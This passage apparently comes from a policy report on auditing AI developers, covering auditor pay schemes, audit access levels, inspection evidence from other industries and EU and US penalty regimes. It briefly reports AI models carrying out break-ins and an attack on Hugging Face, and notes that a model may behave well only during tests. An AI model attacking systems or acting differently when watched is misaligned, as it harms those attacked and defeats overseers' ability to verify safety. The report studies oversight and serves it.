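A government could copy the random assignment of auditors, the central fund and the adequate fee even if it couldn't measure safety at all. But random assignment requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms working in the first year of the study, whereas AI evaluators are few and specialised. For example, Apollo Research mainly tests for deception, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. A government could still choose randomly among the evaluators qualified for each part of an audit.

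Re-checks and bonuses for accuracy are harder to copy in AI. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney ten days later and compare the two readings. The nearest equivalents in AI are a stored model's test scores, records of computing use, and whether anyone responded to a logged alert. A second team could verify these, and bonuses for accuracy would make sense there.

A second team can't re-measure whether a developer took a risk assessment seriously. Two competent auditors could honestly disagree about it, and a bonus for matching the re-check would reward an auditor for guessing what the second team will conclude. Agreement between the teams also proves little if the model behaves well only during tests.

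Planting faults might help where there is nothing to re-measure. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an inspector's employer changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could ask a cooperative developer to remove the response to a safety alert from a copy of its records, and see whether the auditor notices. Repeating this often enough would measure the auditor's detection rate, at least for the kinds of fault someone thought to plant.

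### Bounties and vigilant payments

Gujarat's auditors had many violations to find. But auditors whose income depends on catching careless developers may stop checking once developers take care, as regulators did in the three-group model. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines another way of paying auditors.

Their model has 50 private auditors and 50 AI companies, which race each other to bring a new system to market. Carelessness makes a company faster but risks a disaster. Each auditor decides whether to be diligent, which costs 1 more than being lax. A diligent auditor catches 60% of careless companies in the main example, and a lax one catches none. Companies see whether their auditor is diligent before they choose how to behave, but the government can't. A company chooses to be careful always, never, or only under a diligent auditor. Both groups learn by copying,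 as in the three-group model.

The government can pay auditors a bounty for each careless company they catch. Or it can make what the researchers call a *vigilant* payment, which every auditor receives but has to return if the government discovers that the auditor missed a careless company. The table shows what auditors earn under each scheme when the payment is 1.2, as in the main example.

| What companies do | Diligent auditor, bounty | Lax auditor, bounty | Diligent auditor, vigilant payment | Lax auditor, vigilant payment |
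|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only under a diligent auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

With a bounty of 1.2, being diligent is never worthwhile for an auditor. A bounty above about 1.7 would make it worthwhile as long as all companies are careless. But companies then learn to take care whenever a diligent auditor arrives, so the auditor catches nobody and earns nothing for its diligence. The auditor becomes lax, and the companies go back to being careless. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), the journal version of the paper, concludes that spending more on bounties would not reduce risk.

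Vigilant payments reverse the result when companies adapt to their auditor. Diligent auditors keep the payment because their clients are careful, but lax auditors have to give it back. If lax auditors catch nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of diligence, which is 1 here.

Auditors become complacent again once companies are careful whatever the auditor does. A lax auditor then has no carelessness to miss, so it keeps its 1.2 and saves the cost of diligence. Some companies notice the laxity and become careless, and auditors return to diligence only after companies have again become responsive to it. In the simulations, vigilant payments therefore made many auditors diligent, but never all of them.

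A payment above about 2.8 would make diligence worthwhile even among companies that are always careless. Bova and colleagues warn against paying too much, because auditors would also slow down companies when society gains from taking the risk. If accidents harm outsiders, this worry is much weaker, and the researchers consider larger payments justifiable.

The scheme also depends on the government discovering what auditors miss. In the main model it always does. Suppose instead that it discovers only a share *m* of misses. When companies adapt to their auditor, a lax auditor expects to keep a payment of *g* with probability 1 − *m*, so diligence pays only if

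*m* × *g* > extra cost of diligence.

Becker's condition also applies to auditors. If the government discovers one miss in five, the payment has to be five times as large as in the model, and if it discovers none, no payment is large enough. Bova and colleagues accept that vigilant payments work only if the government can monitor AI companies independently. A government that hires private auditors because it can't monitor the companies itself therefore can't use the scheme.

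Bounties may also lead auditors to exaggerate or invent violations when there are few real ones, which would raise *a*. Bova adds that a public rating that favours auditors with many catches would work like a bounty. Software companies successfully use bounties to reward outsiders who find security flaws, but they offer these themselves and normally face no punishment for the flaws found. If a regulator fined companies based on such reports, the problems in the model could arise there too.

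### What an auditor sees

Even an honest auditor can report only on what it has access to. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which set out how much of a company an auditor would examine and how confident its conclusions could be. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level and rough cost | What the auditor sees | Careless conduct it could reveal | What could still escape |
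|---|---|---|---|
| 1: $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests find; basic failures in safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff from several departments | Negligence; ignored policies in the areas examined; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
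| 3: several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, over several years | Most corner-cutting and concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4: several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware; premises, at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

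Level 1 mostly tests the product, so a developer that skipped its safety work but happened to build a harmless model would probably pass. Level 2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could find out whether the developer did work that leaves no trace in the model. Auditors at this level read records of how staff handled warnings. At OpenAI, they might have discovered that staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, if their sample included that alert.

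Brundage and colleagues particularly worry that an audit may be accurate about one system but misleading about the company as a whole. An auditor may examine the flagship product while the danger lies in an internal prototype, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. Or the company may relax a filter a week after the audit. They therefore want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should count that against the company.

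The scheme's weak point is how auditors are paid. Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the audited company to pay them only at level 3, which they thought might be feasible in early 2027 if large investments began soon. At level 2, they require auditors to disclose their terms, avoid depending on one client, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent research on other ways of paying auditors. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that changing who pays should come first, since auditors there became much more truthful without any new access or technology.

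### Evaluators inside the company

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment, though both promises are voluntary.

Outsiders with the same access as employees could do most of what level 2 requires. If they stayed for years, they could also do part of what level 3 requires. They would see how the company behaves between releases, when auditors of finished products are absent.

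The credibility of evaluators' reports depends on who selects and pays the evaluators, what they may publish and whether the company can dismiss them. If a developer picks its own evaluators and can end the arrangement, they have much the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors, even if they take no fee. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure in existing assessments, where evaluators need a developer's goodwill to see its next model. The promises would be more credible if an outside body chose the evaluators and the developer couldn't dismiss them for what they found.

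### Capture, secrecy, cost and scarce experts

Critics of private auditing expect auditors to end up serving the industry. Many AI experts own shares in the leading developers or have worked for them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, and let its recent employees contribute only to narrow technical tasks. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants after the Enron scandal.

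Some of these rules fit the industry badly. Auditors elsewhere often have to keep each client below 10% or 15% of their revenue. A firm that audited only leading AI developers, for equal fees, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be many more than seven such developers. Auditors in Gujarat also faced rotation and the threat of losing their licences, yet most of their readings were unreliable until somebody checked them. An oversight body that repeats part of the auditors' work therefore protects against capture better than one that only checks their independence on paper.

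Developers object that deep access could expose trade secrets or help someone steal a model. Companies already let outsiders see sensitive material during mergers and security tests, and AI auditors could similarly work on the developer's premises and computers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried secure hardware that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Secrecy would also mean that users see only a summary of the audit, so someone they trust, such as the oversight body, has to read the full version.

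For the largest developers, an audit at any level would be a minor expense, but $1 million could be a serious burden for a start-up. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal only for the most advanced companies. They think automation could lower the price, but that auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the saving. Paying auditors to be vigilant could cost more than the audits themselves. If a thorough audit costs $1 million more than a superficial one and the government discovers one miss in five, it has to offer auditors more than $5 million per audit to make thoroughness worthwhile. A levy on developers could fund these payments and would separate the auditor's pay from the company under audit.

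The shortage of experts is harder to solve with money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI. They think these organisations could cover the industry at the lower levels with help from accounting and security firms, but not at the highest. Re-checks would need a second, independent group of experts.

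Suppose a government has enough experts either to audit a quarter of developers thoroughly each year, with *d* at 80% and *a* at 10%, or to audit all of them superficially, with *d* at 20% and *a* at 10%. If care costs $20 million, the thorough audits require a penalty of about $114 million, and false alarms cost each careful developer about $3 million on average. The superficial audits require a penalty of $200 million, and false alarms cost each careful developer $20 million on average. A larger penalty can make up for the developers that thorough auditors don't reach, so it is better to audit a few developers thoroughly, in an order they can't predict, than to audit all of them superficially.

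## What inspections and penalties have done in other industries

Auditing a few developers thoroughly and raising the penalty works only if companies respond to a heavier penalty about as strongly as to a higher chance of being caught. In Becker's theory, doubling either has the same effect on a risk-neutral company. Studies of polluting factories and dangerous workplaces give some evidence of how companies respond in practice, but they rarely compare the two effects directly. *Certainty of Punishment*, a paper on environmental enforcement, notes that several earlier studies had estimated the effects of certainty and severity separately, but none had formally compared them.

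### Fines at American paper mills

In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) used records from 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills between 1988 and 1996. Each mill's permit limited its discharges of two common water pollutants, and the mill had to report those discharges every month. Regulators therefore usually learned of a violation without an inspection, but the mills were unsure whether the regulator would act. Over the period, the mills committed 423 violations and received 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

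Shimshack and Ward estimated how many violations a state's mills would have committed in the year after a fine if the regulator had not imposed it. They made similar estimates for inspections and for milder formal actions, such as official notices and orders.

| Regulator's action | Number in the data | Estimated effect over the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 24 | About two thirds fewer violations across the state |
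| Formal notice or order without a fine | 44 | None detected |
| Inspection | 2,132 | Fewer violations at the inspected mill |

Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had. In the second year the reduction shrank to about 27%, which was not statistically significant. Only a little over 2% of mills were in breach in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction would bring the figure below 1%.

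A fine seems to have worked mainly by showing every mill in the state that the regulator was prepared to punish violations it already knew about. The chance of discovery hardly changed, but the chance that discovery would lead to a penalty appeared to rise, so this is evidence about the certainty of punishment once a violation is discovered.

The study provides much less evidence about whether the size of fines matters. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a 1% increase in the total amount of fines reduced violations by 0.11%. If this held for larger changes, doubling the fines would cut violations by only about 7%. But most of the monthly observations followed a year with no fines, so the estimate largely reflects the difference between some fine and none. Twenty-four fines, ranging from $500 to $600,000, are too few to show the effect of size.

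Shimshack and Ward cite a more direct test of penalty severity by Stafford, who found in 2002 that violations of hazardous-waste rules fell after the maximum penalty rose. Stafford compared violations before and after the change and had no data on the penalties regulators imposed, so other changes at the time could explain part of the fall.

The main weakness of the paper-mill study is that it relies on the mills' own reports. If a fine frightened mills into hiding violations, the records would look the same as if it had made them pollute less. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present and found no significant difference. However, inspectors had to discuss each visit with the mill's managers beforehand, and a mill could have cut its discharges until they left. Regulators may also have imposed fines after unusually bad periods, when violations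 would have fallen anyway. But bad periods lasted no more than about three months, and fines came more than five months after the violation on average, so this probably explains little of the effect.

In a later study of Clean Water Act enforcement, Shimshack and Ward (2019) found that an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when it was aimed at firms that seldom broke the rules. The difference arose because the regulator rarely had to carry out its threats against these firms, which were no more responsive to threats than frequent violators. The calculation includes the expense of imposing sanctions, so the advantage would be smaller for a regulator that could impose them at almost no expense.

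### Harrington's puzzle

The paper mills complied most of the time although regulators rarely fined them. The economist Winston Harrington had pointed out this pattern in 1988. *A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) quotes his three observations about American pollution control: regulators checked most polluters infrequently, most states rarely imposed penalties even when they found violations, and polluters were still thought to comply much of the time. It is unclear why they complied if the expected penalty was so small.

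Harrington's explanation was that a regulator can treat firms differently based on their records. Suppose compliance costs a factory $20,000 a year and the largest legal fine is $30,000. If the regulator inspects half of all factories each year, a violator expects to pay $15,000 a year in fines, so every factory violates.

Now suppose the regulator divides the factories into a lenient group and a strict group. It inspects each factory in the lenient group one year in five, and if it finds a violation, it moves the factory to the strict group without a fine. It inspects half the factories in the strict group each year and fines violators $30,000. A factory that complies in the strict group has a 10% chance each year of returning to the lenient group.

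A factory that always violates ends up in the strict group for good, at an average cost of $15,000 a year, while one that always complies pays $20,000. The cheapest strategy is to violate in the lenient group and comply in the strict one, which costs about $13,300 a year on average. A factory that does this spends about five years at a time in the lenient group and ten in the strict one, so it complies two thirds of the time. The regulator carries out fewer inspections than before and never collects a fine from it. This comparison assumes that the factory gives future years as much weight as the present one.

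*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) found that compliance in the laboratory changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation, in which the regulator overlooks some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

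Nyborg and Telle doubt that there is much of a puzzle. Several later papers that call it an established fact rely on Harrington or on the sources he used. Studies from the United States and Britain do describe lax enforcement, but two of them also report violation rates often well above 50%. Showing that there is a puzzle would also require evidence that compliance cost more than the expected penalty, and reliable figures on compliance costs are scarce.

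Their data from Norway broadly match what Becker's theory would predict, though at first they look like another case of the puzzle. Between 1992 and 2000, the pollution authority on average inspected each firm that had to submit yearly reports only once every 27 months, and it seldom fined those it caught. Minor violations, which it treated mildly, were common. It rarely found serious and persistent violations, for which firms had good reason to expect harsh punishment. A firm usually received a warning letter and a deadline first, and faced fines or the loss of its permit if it did not respond.

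Even rare inspections could catch violators. Norwegian inspectors concentrated on equipment, maintenance and internal routines, and could spend several days interviewing staff and reading records. Nyborg and Telle argue that a manager would find it very difficult to hide systematic neglect from such a visit, but that an inspection every other year would almost never catch someone who poured waste into a river for five minutes a month. Firms also had to pay up to about €25,000 for an inspection, so the threat of more frequent visits was itself a penalty. The Norwegian evidence is limited because it doesn't compare similar firms facing different penalties. Serious violations could also seem rare because firms hid them better.

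### What more inspections achieve

*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2013) reports a later and better test, a small field experiment in which Norway's environmental regulator assigned firms to different treatments at random (Telle, 2012). Telling firms that audits would become more frequent had no effect on their compliance, but firms that had been audited complied substantially better afterwards. Auditors who visited also found more violations than firms reported when they audited themselves, which is a reason for caution about the American paper mills' reports. The experiment can't easily show why the audits worked. A visit may make a firm more afraid of the next one, or help it learn what to fix.

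A regulator in an Indian state raised inspections at randomly chosen factories to the required minimum. These factories were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and cited for violations. But the regulator was no more likely to identify the worst polluters or impose costly penalties, and compliance improved only marginally. More inspections may achieve little if firms don't expect serious penalties.

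Workplace-safety inspections have had clearer benefits. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with similar ones it had not. In 2012 they reported fewer injuries at the inspected workplaces and no detectable loss of jobs. The comparison is strong, but it doesn't isolate the fear of punishment, because an inspection could bring advice, orders and fines together. In 2020, Johnson found that press releases about safety penalties improved compliance at other workplaces nearby. Like the paper-mill study, this suggests that companies learn from what happens to their neighbours, although it measures the effect of publicity, not the effect of a fine's size.

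Fewer violations do not always mean less harm. *Effects of inspections on plants' regulatory and environmental performance* (Telle, 2004) found that Norwegian factories more likely to be inspected committed fewer violations but had higher emissions. Inspectors may have concentrated on heavy polluters, or factories may have focused on the requirements that inspectors checked. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it compares factories that the regulator had reasons to treat differently.

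Company size may also matter. *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that in the 1980s, paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. The largest AI developers might likewise respond little to an inspection unless a penalty could follow. But the study covered one industry four decades ago, and regulators didn't choose at random which mills to inspect.

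### People and companies

Criminologists have studied the certainty and severity of punishment in much more detail for individuals than for companies. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, concludes that the chance of being caught deters crime more reliably than the severity of the punishment. Lengthening already long prison sentences seems to add little deterrence.

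There are good reasons not to apply findings about individual offenders directly to companies. The extra years of a long prison sentence are far in the future, and many offenders act on impulse or don't know what sentence they risk. A company pays a fine soon after the decision, and its lawyers can look up the maximum before it decides what to do. Police officers can also prevent street crime by being there, whereas an inspector who visits once a year is unlikely to be present when engineers skip a test. Severity could therefore matter more for companies than for individuals. But shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine, and the manager who chose to save money may have left by then.

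The evidence on companies is mixed. *What Works?*, a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, found that punitive sanctions alone had no consistent effect. Combinations of measures, such as inspections, penalties and advice, had the clearest effect. The review had to pool very different offences and kinds of evidence, and few of the studies were experiments. It may also understate the effect of penalties. Shimshack and Ward note that, as far as they knew, all earlier studies of environmental enforcement at individual plants had measured only the punished plant's behaviour, and so missed most of the effect that their own study found.

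### Fines treated as prices

A small penalty can increase violations. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. Some centres introduced a small fine for lateness. More parents then came late at those centres, but not at the centres without a fine. When the fine was dropped, lateness stayed at the higher level.

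Poor monitoring can't explain this, because the teachers saw every late parent. Parents may have felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting before the fine, and afterwards felt that they were paying for a service. Or they may have feared a worse consequence, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. The study's main weakness as evidence about AI developers is that it covers a few centres, a small fine and private individuals who knew the person they were inconveniencing. A large company may feel less guilt to begin with.

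Economists sometimes accept people treating a fine as a price. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or pay to take it to a disposal site. If the firm must pay for any harm and is always caught, the best fine equals the harm. Suppose the pollutant would do $100,000 of harm. A firm that can dispose of it for $60,000 will do so. A firm that would have to spend $150,000 will pollute and pay the $100,000 fine, which costs society less than disposal would.

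When a law requires a particular standard of care, however, and the regulator makes no mistakes, the fine can exceed the harm without discouraging useful activity. A legislature that wants every AI developer to assess its models for catastrophic risks presumably doesn't want developers to pay a fine instead. But a developer that saves $20 million by skipping the assessment and expects a $2 million fine may treat the fine as a business expense. It could also conclude that the government doesn't consider the assessment very important.

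The paper mills' fines were small too, but they reduced violations. A mill that polluted again could expect further fines, bad publicity and a worse relationship with its regulator. If parents at the day-care centres had lost their child's place after a third late collection, the fine might have worked as a warning too. A regulator that starts with small fines should therefore make clear that repeated or deliberate carelessness will bring much heavier penalties.

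### What carries over to AI

These studies were possible because hundreds of similar firms faced the same rules for years. Shimshack and Ward had 32,953 monthly observations. If a government audited twelve AI developers every year for seven years and imposed its first fine halfway through, researchers would have 42 audits before the fine and 42 after it. A fall from eight breaches to three could easily be due to chance. Developers also change their models, staff and safety methods much faster than a paper mill replaces its equipment, so later audits would cover somewhat different activity.

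The other difference is that a mill's permit states how much it may discharge, and anyone with the right equipment can check whether it has exceeded that limit. Firms can still cheat, as Volkswagen and the Gujarat factories did, but a second measurement can usually expose them. As discussed earlier, much of an AI developer's safety work produces nothing that can be measured again.

We therefore shouldn't expect the first fine on an AI developer to cut carelessness by two thirds. Other developers will probably notice it, since there are few of them and the press follows them closely, but what they learn depends on the reason for the fine. If the regulator fines a company for releasing a model without a required test, its rivals learn to run the test, but if the fine is for documents that an inspector found unconvincing, they may only learn to write more convincing ones.

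The Norwegian experiment suggests that regulators should not rely on announcements. In the inspection models discussed earlier, developers are careful because they believe the announced inspection rate. Norwegian firms had presumably dealt with their regulator for years, and the announcement still didn't change their behaviour. A new AI regulator has no such history, so it will probably have to carry out some inspections before developers take its plans seriously.

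Infrequent inspections can also work for AI if carelessness leaves lasting evidence. An inspector who comes every two years could still discover that a developer has no incident-response team or, if it has kept the logs, that nobody has read its safety alerts for months. The inspector would probably miss a team that switched off a safeguard for one night and deleted the record.

Harrington's two groups are harder to copy for AI. A firm in the strict group has a reason to comply because inspectors can see that it has complied and move it back to the lenient group. If an AI regulator can't tell careful developers from careless ones, both return to the lenient group at the same rate, and neither gains anything by taking care. The factories' regulator could at least measure the pollution. None of these studies tested whether penalties work when inspectors cannot recognise a violation.

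## The penalties and monitoring powers now in law

Whether regulators can recognise a careless AI developer depends partly on what the law lets them examine and what counts as a breach. As of December 2026, the European Union has wide powers to investigate developers and can fine them up to 3% of their turnover. California and New York rely mainly on what developers publish and report, and their maximum fines range from $1 million to $3 million per violation.

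### What the European Commission can examine

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough that their failures could affect public safety or the European market as a whole. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to test their models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models against intruders.

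The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. *Article 91* allows the Commission to request a developer's compliance documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if the developer's paperwork is in order.

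The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the computers that run it, and anything else the developer's employees can access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing, so the developer has less chance to adapt to the test.

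The Commission chooses the experts and must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert. This arrangement resembles the reformed audits in Gujarat more than METR's visit to OpenAI, where access was voluntary and the company could remove material from the report.

These powers are strongest over the model itself. Neither the two articles nor the regulation mentions interviewing engineers or searching offices, so the Office would depend largely on records it knew to ask for when trying to find out whether anybody had read a safety alert.

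Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These safeguards should lower the false-alarm rate, but they also make it harder to penalise a developer whose carelessness left little evidence.

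A developer that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard must show in some other adequate way that it meets the duties on systemic risk. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts this period, but the total is normally capped at ten years.

A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers faces the same maximum fine as one that neglects its safety work. A refusal is far easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, so *d* should be close to 100% and *a* close to zero. But marginal deterrence is weak, because a developer that has already neglected its safety work risks little more by lying about it unless the Commission fines the lie separately.

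### American laws and the White House accord

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. These companies break the law if they fail to publish a required document, fail to report a serious incident, make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or don't follow their own safety framework. The state's Attorney General has to sue and prove the breach. The law gives the state no right to test a model or examine a developer's systems.

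New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 signing announcement, developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General can sue a developer that doesn't submit a required report or makes false statements, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the industry.

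Illinois's SB 315 differs from both laws in requiring the yearly audits mentioned earlier.

The White House accord has no legal force. Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

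| Regime | What the authority can see | What counts as a breach | Who has to prove it | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents on request; the model, up to employee-level access | Neglecting a duty; refusing access; misleading answers | Commission; developers outside the code must also show how they comply | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties: August 2025; enforcement: August 2026 |
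| California, SB 53 | Published documents; incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Missing documents or reports; false statements; not following its own framework | Attorney General, in court | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published documents; incident reports | Missing reports; false statements | Attorney General, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
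| White House accord | What companies agree to show | None in law | Nobody | None | Signed September 2026 |

### The largest saving each fine can deter

As derived earlier, care pays when *q* × (*d* − *a*) × *F* is at least *c*. The left side is therefore the largest saving at which a fine can still deter carelessness. The table uses three sets of assumed values for *q*, *d* and *a*. In the first, the regulator examines every developer and the gap between *d* and *a* is 50 percentage points. In the second, it examines one developer in four. In the third, it examines every developer but the gap is only two points.

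| Maximum fine | Every developer examined, gap of 50 points | One in four examined, gap of 50 points | Every developer examined, gap of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; New York, first violation) | $0.5 million | $0.125 million | $0.02 million |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | $1.5 million | $0.375 million | $0.06 million |
| €15 million (EU, developers with a turnover below €500 million) | €7.5 million | €1.9 million | €0.3 million |
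| $1.5 billion (EU, developer with a turnover of $50 billion) | $750 million | $188 million | $30 million |

Illinois's yearly audits would put a developer in the first or third column, depending on how much the auditors can find out. Under the accord, every figure is zero, although a company that broke its promise might still lose customers or face stricter laws.

Developers don't usually publish what their safety work costs. The closest documented figures are Brundage and colleagues' estimates for outside audits, which start at $300,000–600,000. Even under the first set of assumptions, a single $1 million fine would deter a developer only from skipping the cheaper basic audits.

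Delay can cost much more than an audit. Suppose a company with a turnover of $50 billion expects a new model to raise its sales by 10%. Each week of delay would postpone about $96 million in sales. Under the first set of assumptions, the maximum European fine could deter a developer from skipping safety work to avoid a delay of almost eight weeks, while the maximum Californian fine for one violation could do so only if the delay were less than an hour. These figures overstate the company's loss from delay, because it keeps only part of its sales as profit and may recover some of them later, but the European fine would still deter far more than the Californian one.

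California can fine a developer for each violation, so the total penalty can exceed $1 million. But under the first set of assumptions, deterring a developer from saving $20 million would take $40 million in fines, which means 40 separate violations. That many violations is plausible if a company repeatedly fails to report incidents, but much less so if it skips one expensive assessment.

The European maximum isn't always large enough either. A fine of 3% of turnover reaches $40 million only if the developer's turnover is at least about $1.3 billion. A smaller company that could save the same $20 million on a similarly dangerous model would still profit from carelessness. The Commission must also keep fines proportionate to the gravity and duration of a breach, so most will presumably be well below the maximum. If developers expect to be fined a tenth of the maximum, the $750 million in the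 table becomes $75 million.

The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost a large developer more than a fine. If the company with a turnover of $50 billion made a fifth of its sales in the EU and had to stop them all, it would lose $1.5 billion in sales within about eight weeks. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. This lets the Commission act quickly, but it will probably also stop careful developers by mistake more often.

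### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents developers before the Office. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. The first set covered security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor models already on the market. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office.

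Enforcement is easier for the second set. Anyone can check whether a summary exists, so the Office could identify these companies without judging the quality of their safety work. The requests about security can't be settled by such a simple check.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, at first declined to name the companies that had received the information requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about break-ins by their models during the summer. The EU AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post relaying the Euronews story.

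Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack as an internal prototype. But developers have to assess systemic risks that may arise from the *development* of a model they sell. If the exemption covers such prototypes, the maximum fine would not apply to some of the most dangerous work.

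The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January, according to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, as relayed in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The sources expected the case to rest on a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. According to that report, the Commission had not yet opened a formal case against either company or fined one. Its requests show that it will use its powers, but developers still can't tell what evidence it will accept as proof of negligence.

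In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose cybersecurity abilities it classed as high. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

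Both sides relied on the same public documents and disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. A larger fine would not settle that question. It could encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks, because under SB 53 a developer largely chooses the promises the state will hold it to. The developer can also change those promises, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

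### Whether weak rules can make AI less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a low standard could reduce safety. In its model, a *provider* builds a general-purpose AI system, and a *specialist* adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which is higher when the product is safer.

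Suppose that they split the revenue equally and that it equals the product's final level of safety. If the provider contributes *x* and the specialist adds *y*, their profits are

(*x* + *y*)/2 − *x*² for the provider, and

(*x* + *y*)/2 − *y*² for the specialist.

Without regulation, the provider and the specialist each contribute 0.25, because beyond that point more safety work costs each of them more than its half of the extra revenue. The final level of safety is 0.5. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, which it already exceeds. The provider stops its own safety work, knowing that the specialist will still meet the standard because a small profit is better than none. The specialist has no reason to go further, so safety falls to 0.4.

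| Minimum standard | Provider's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the specialist only | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the provider and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

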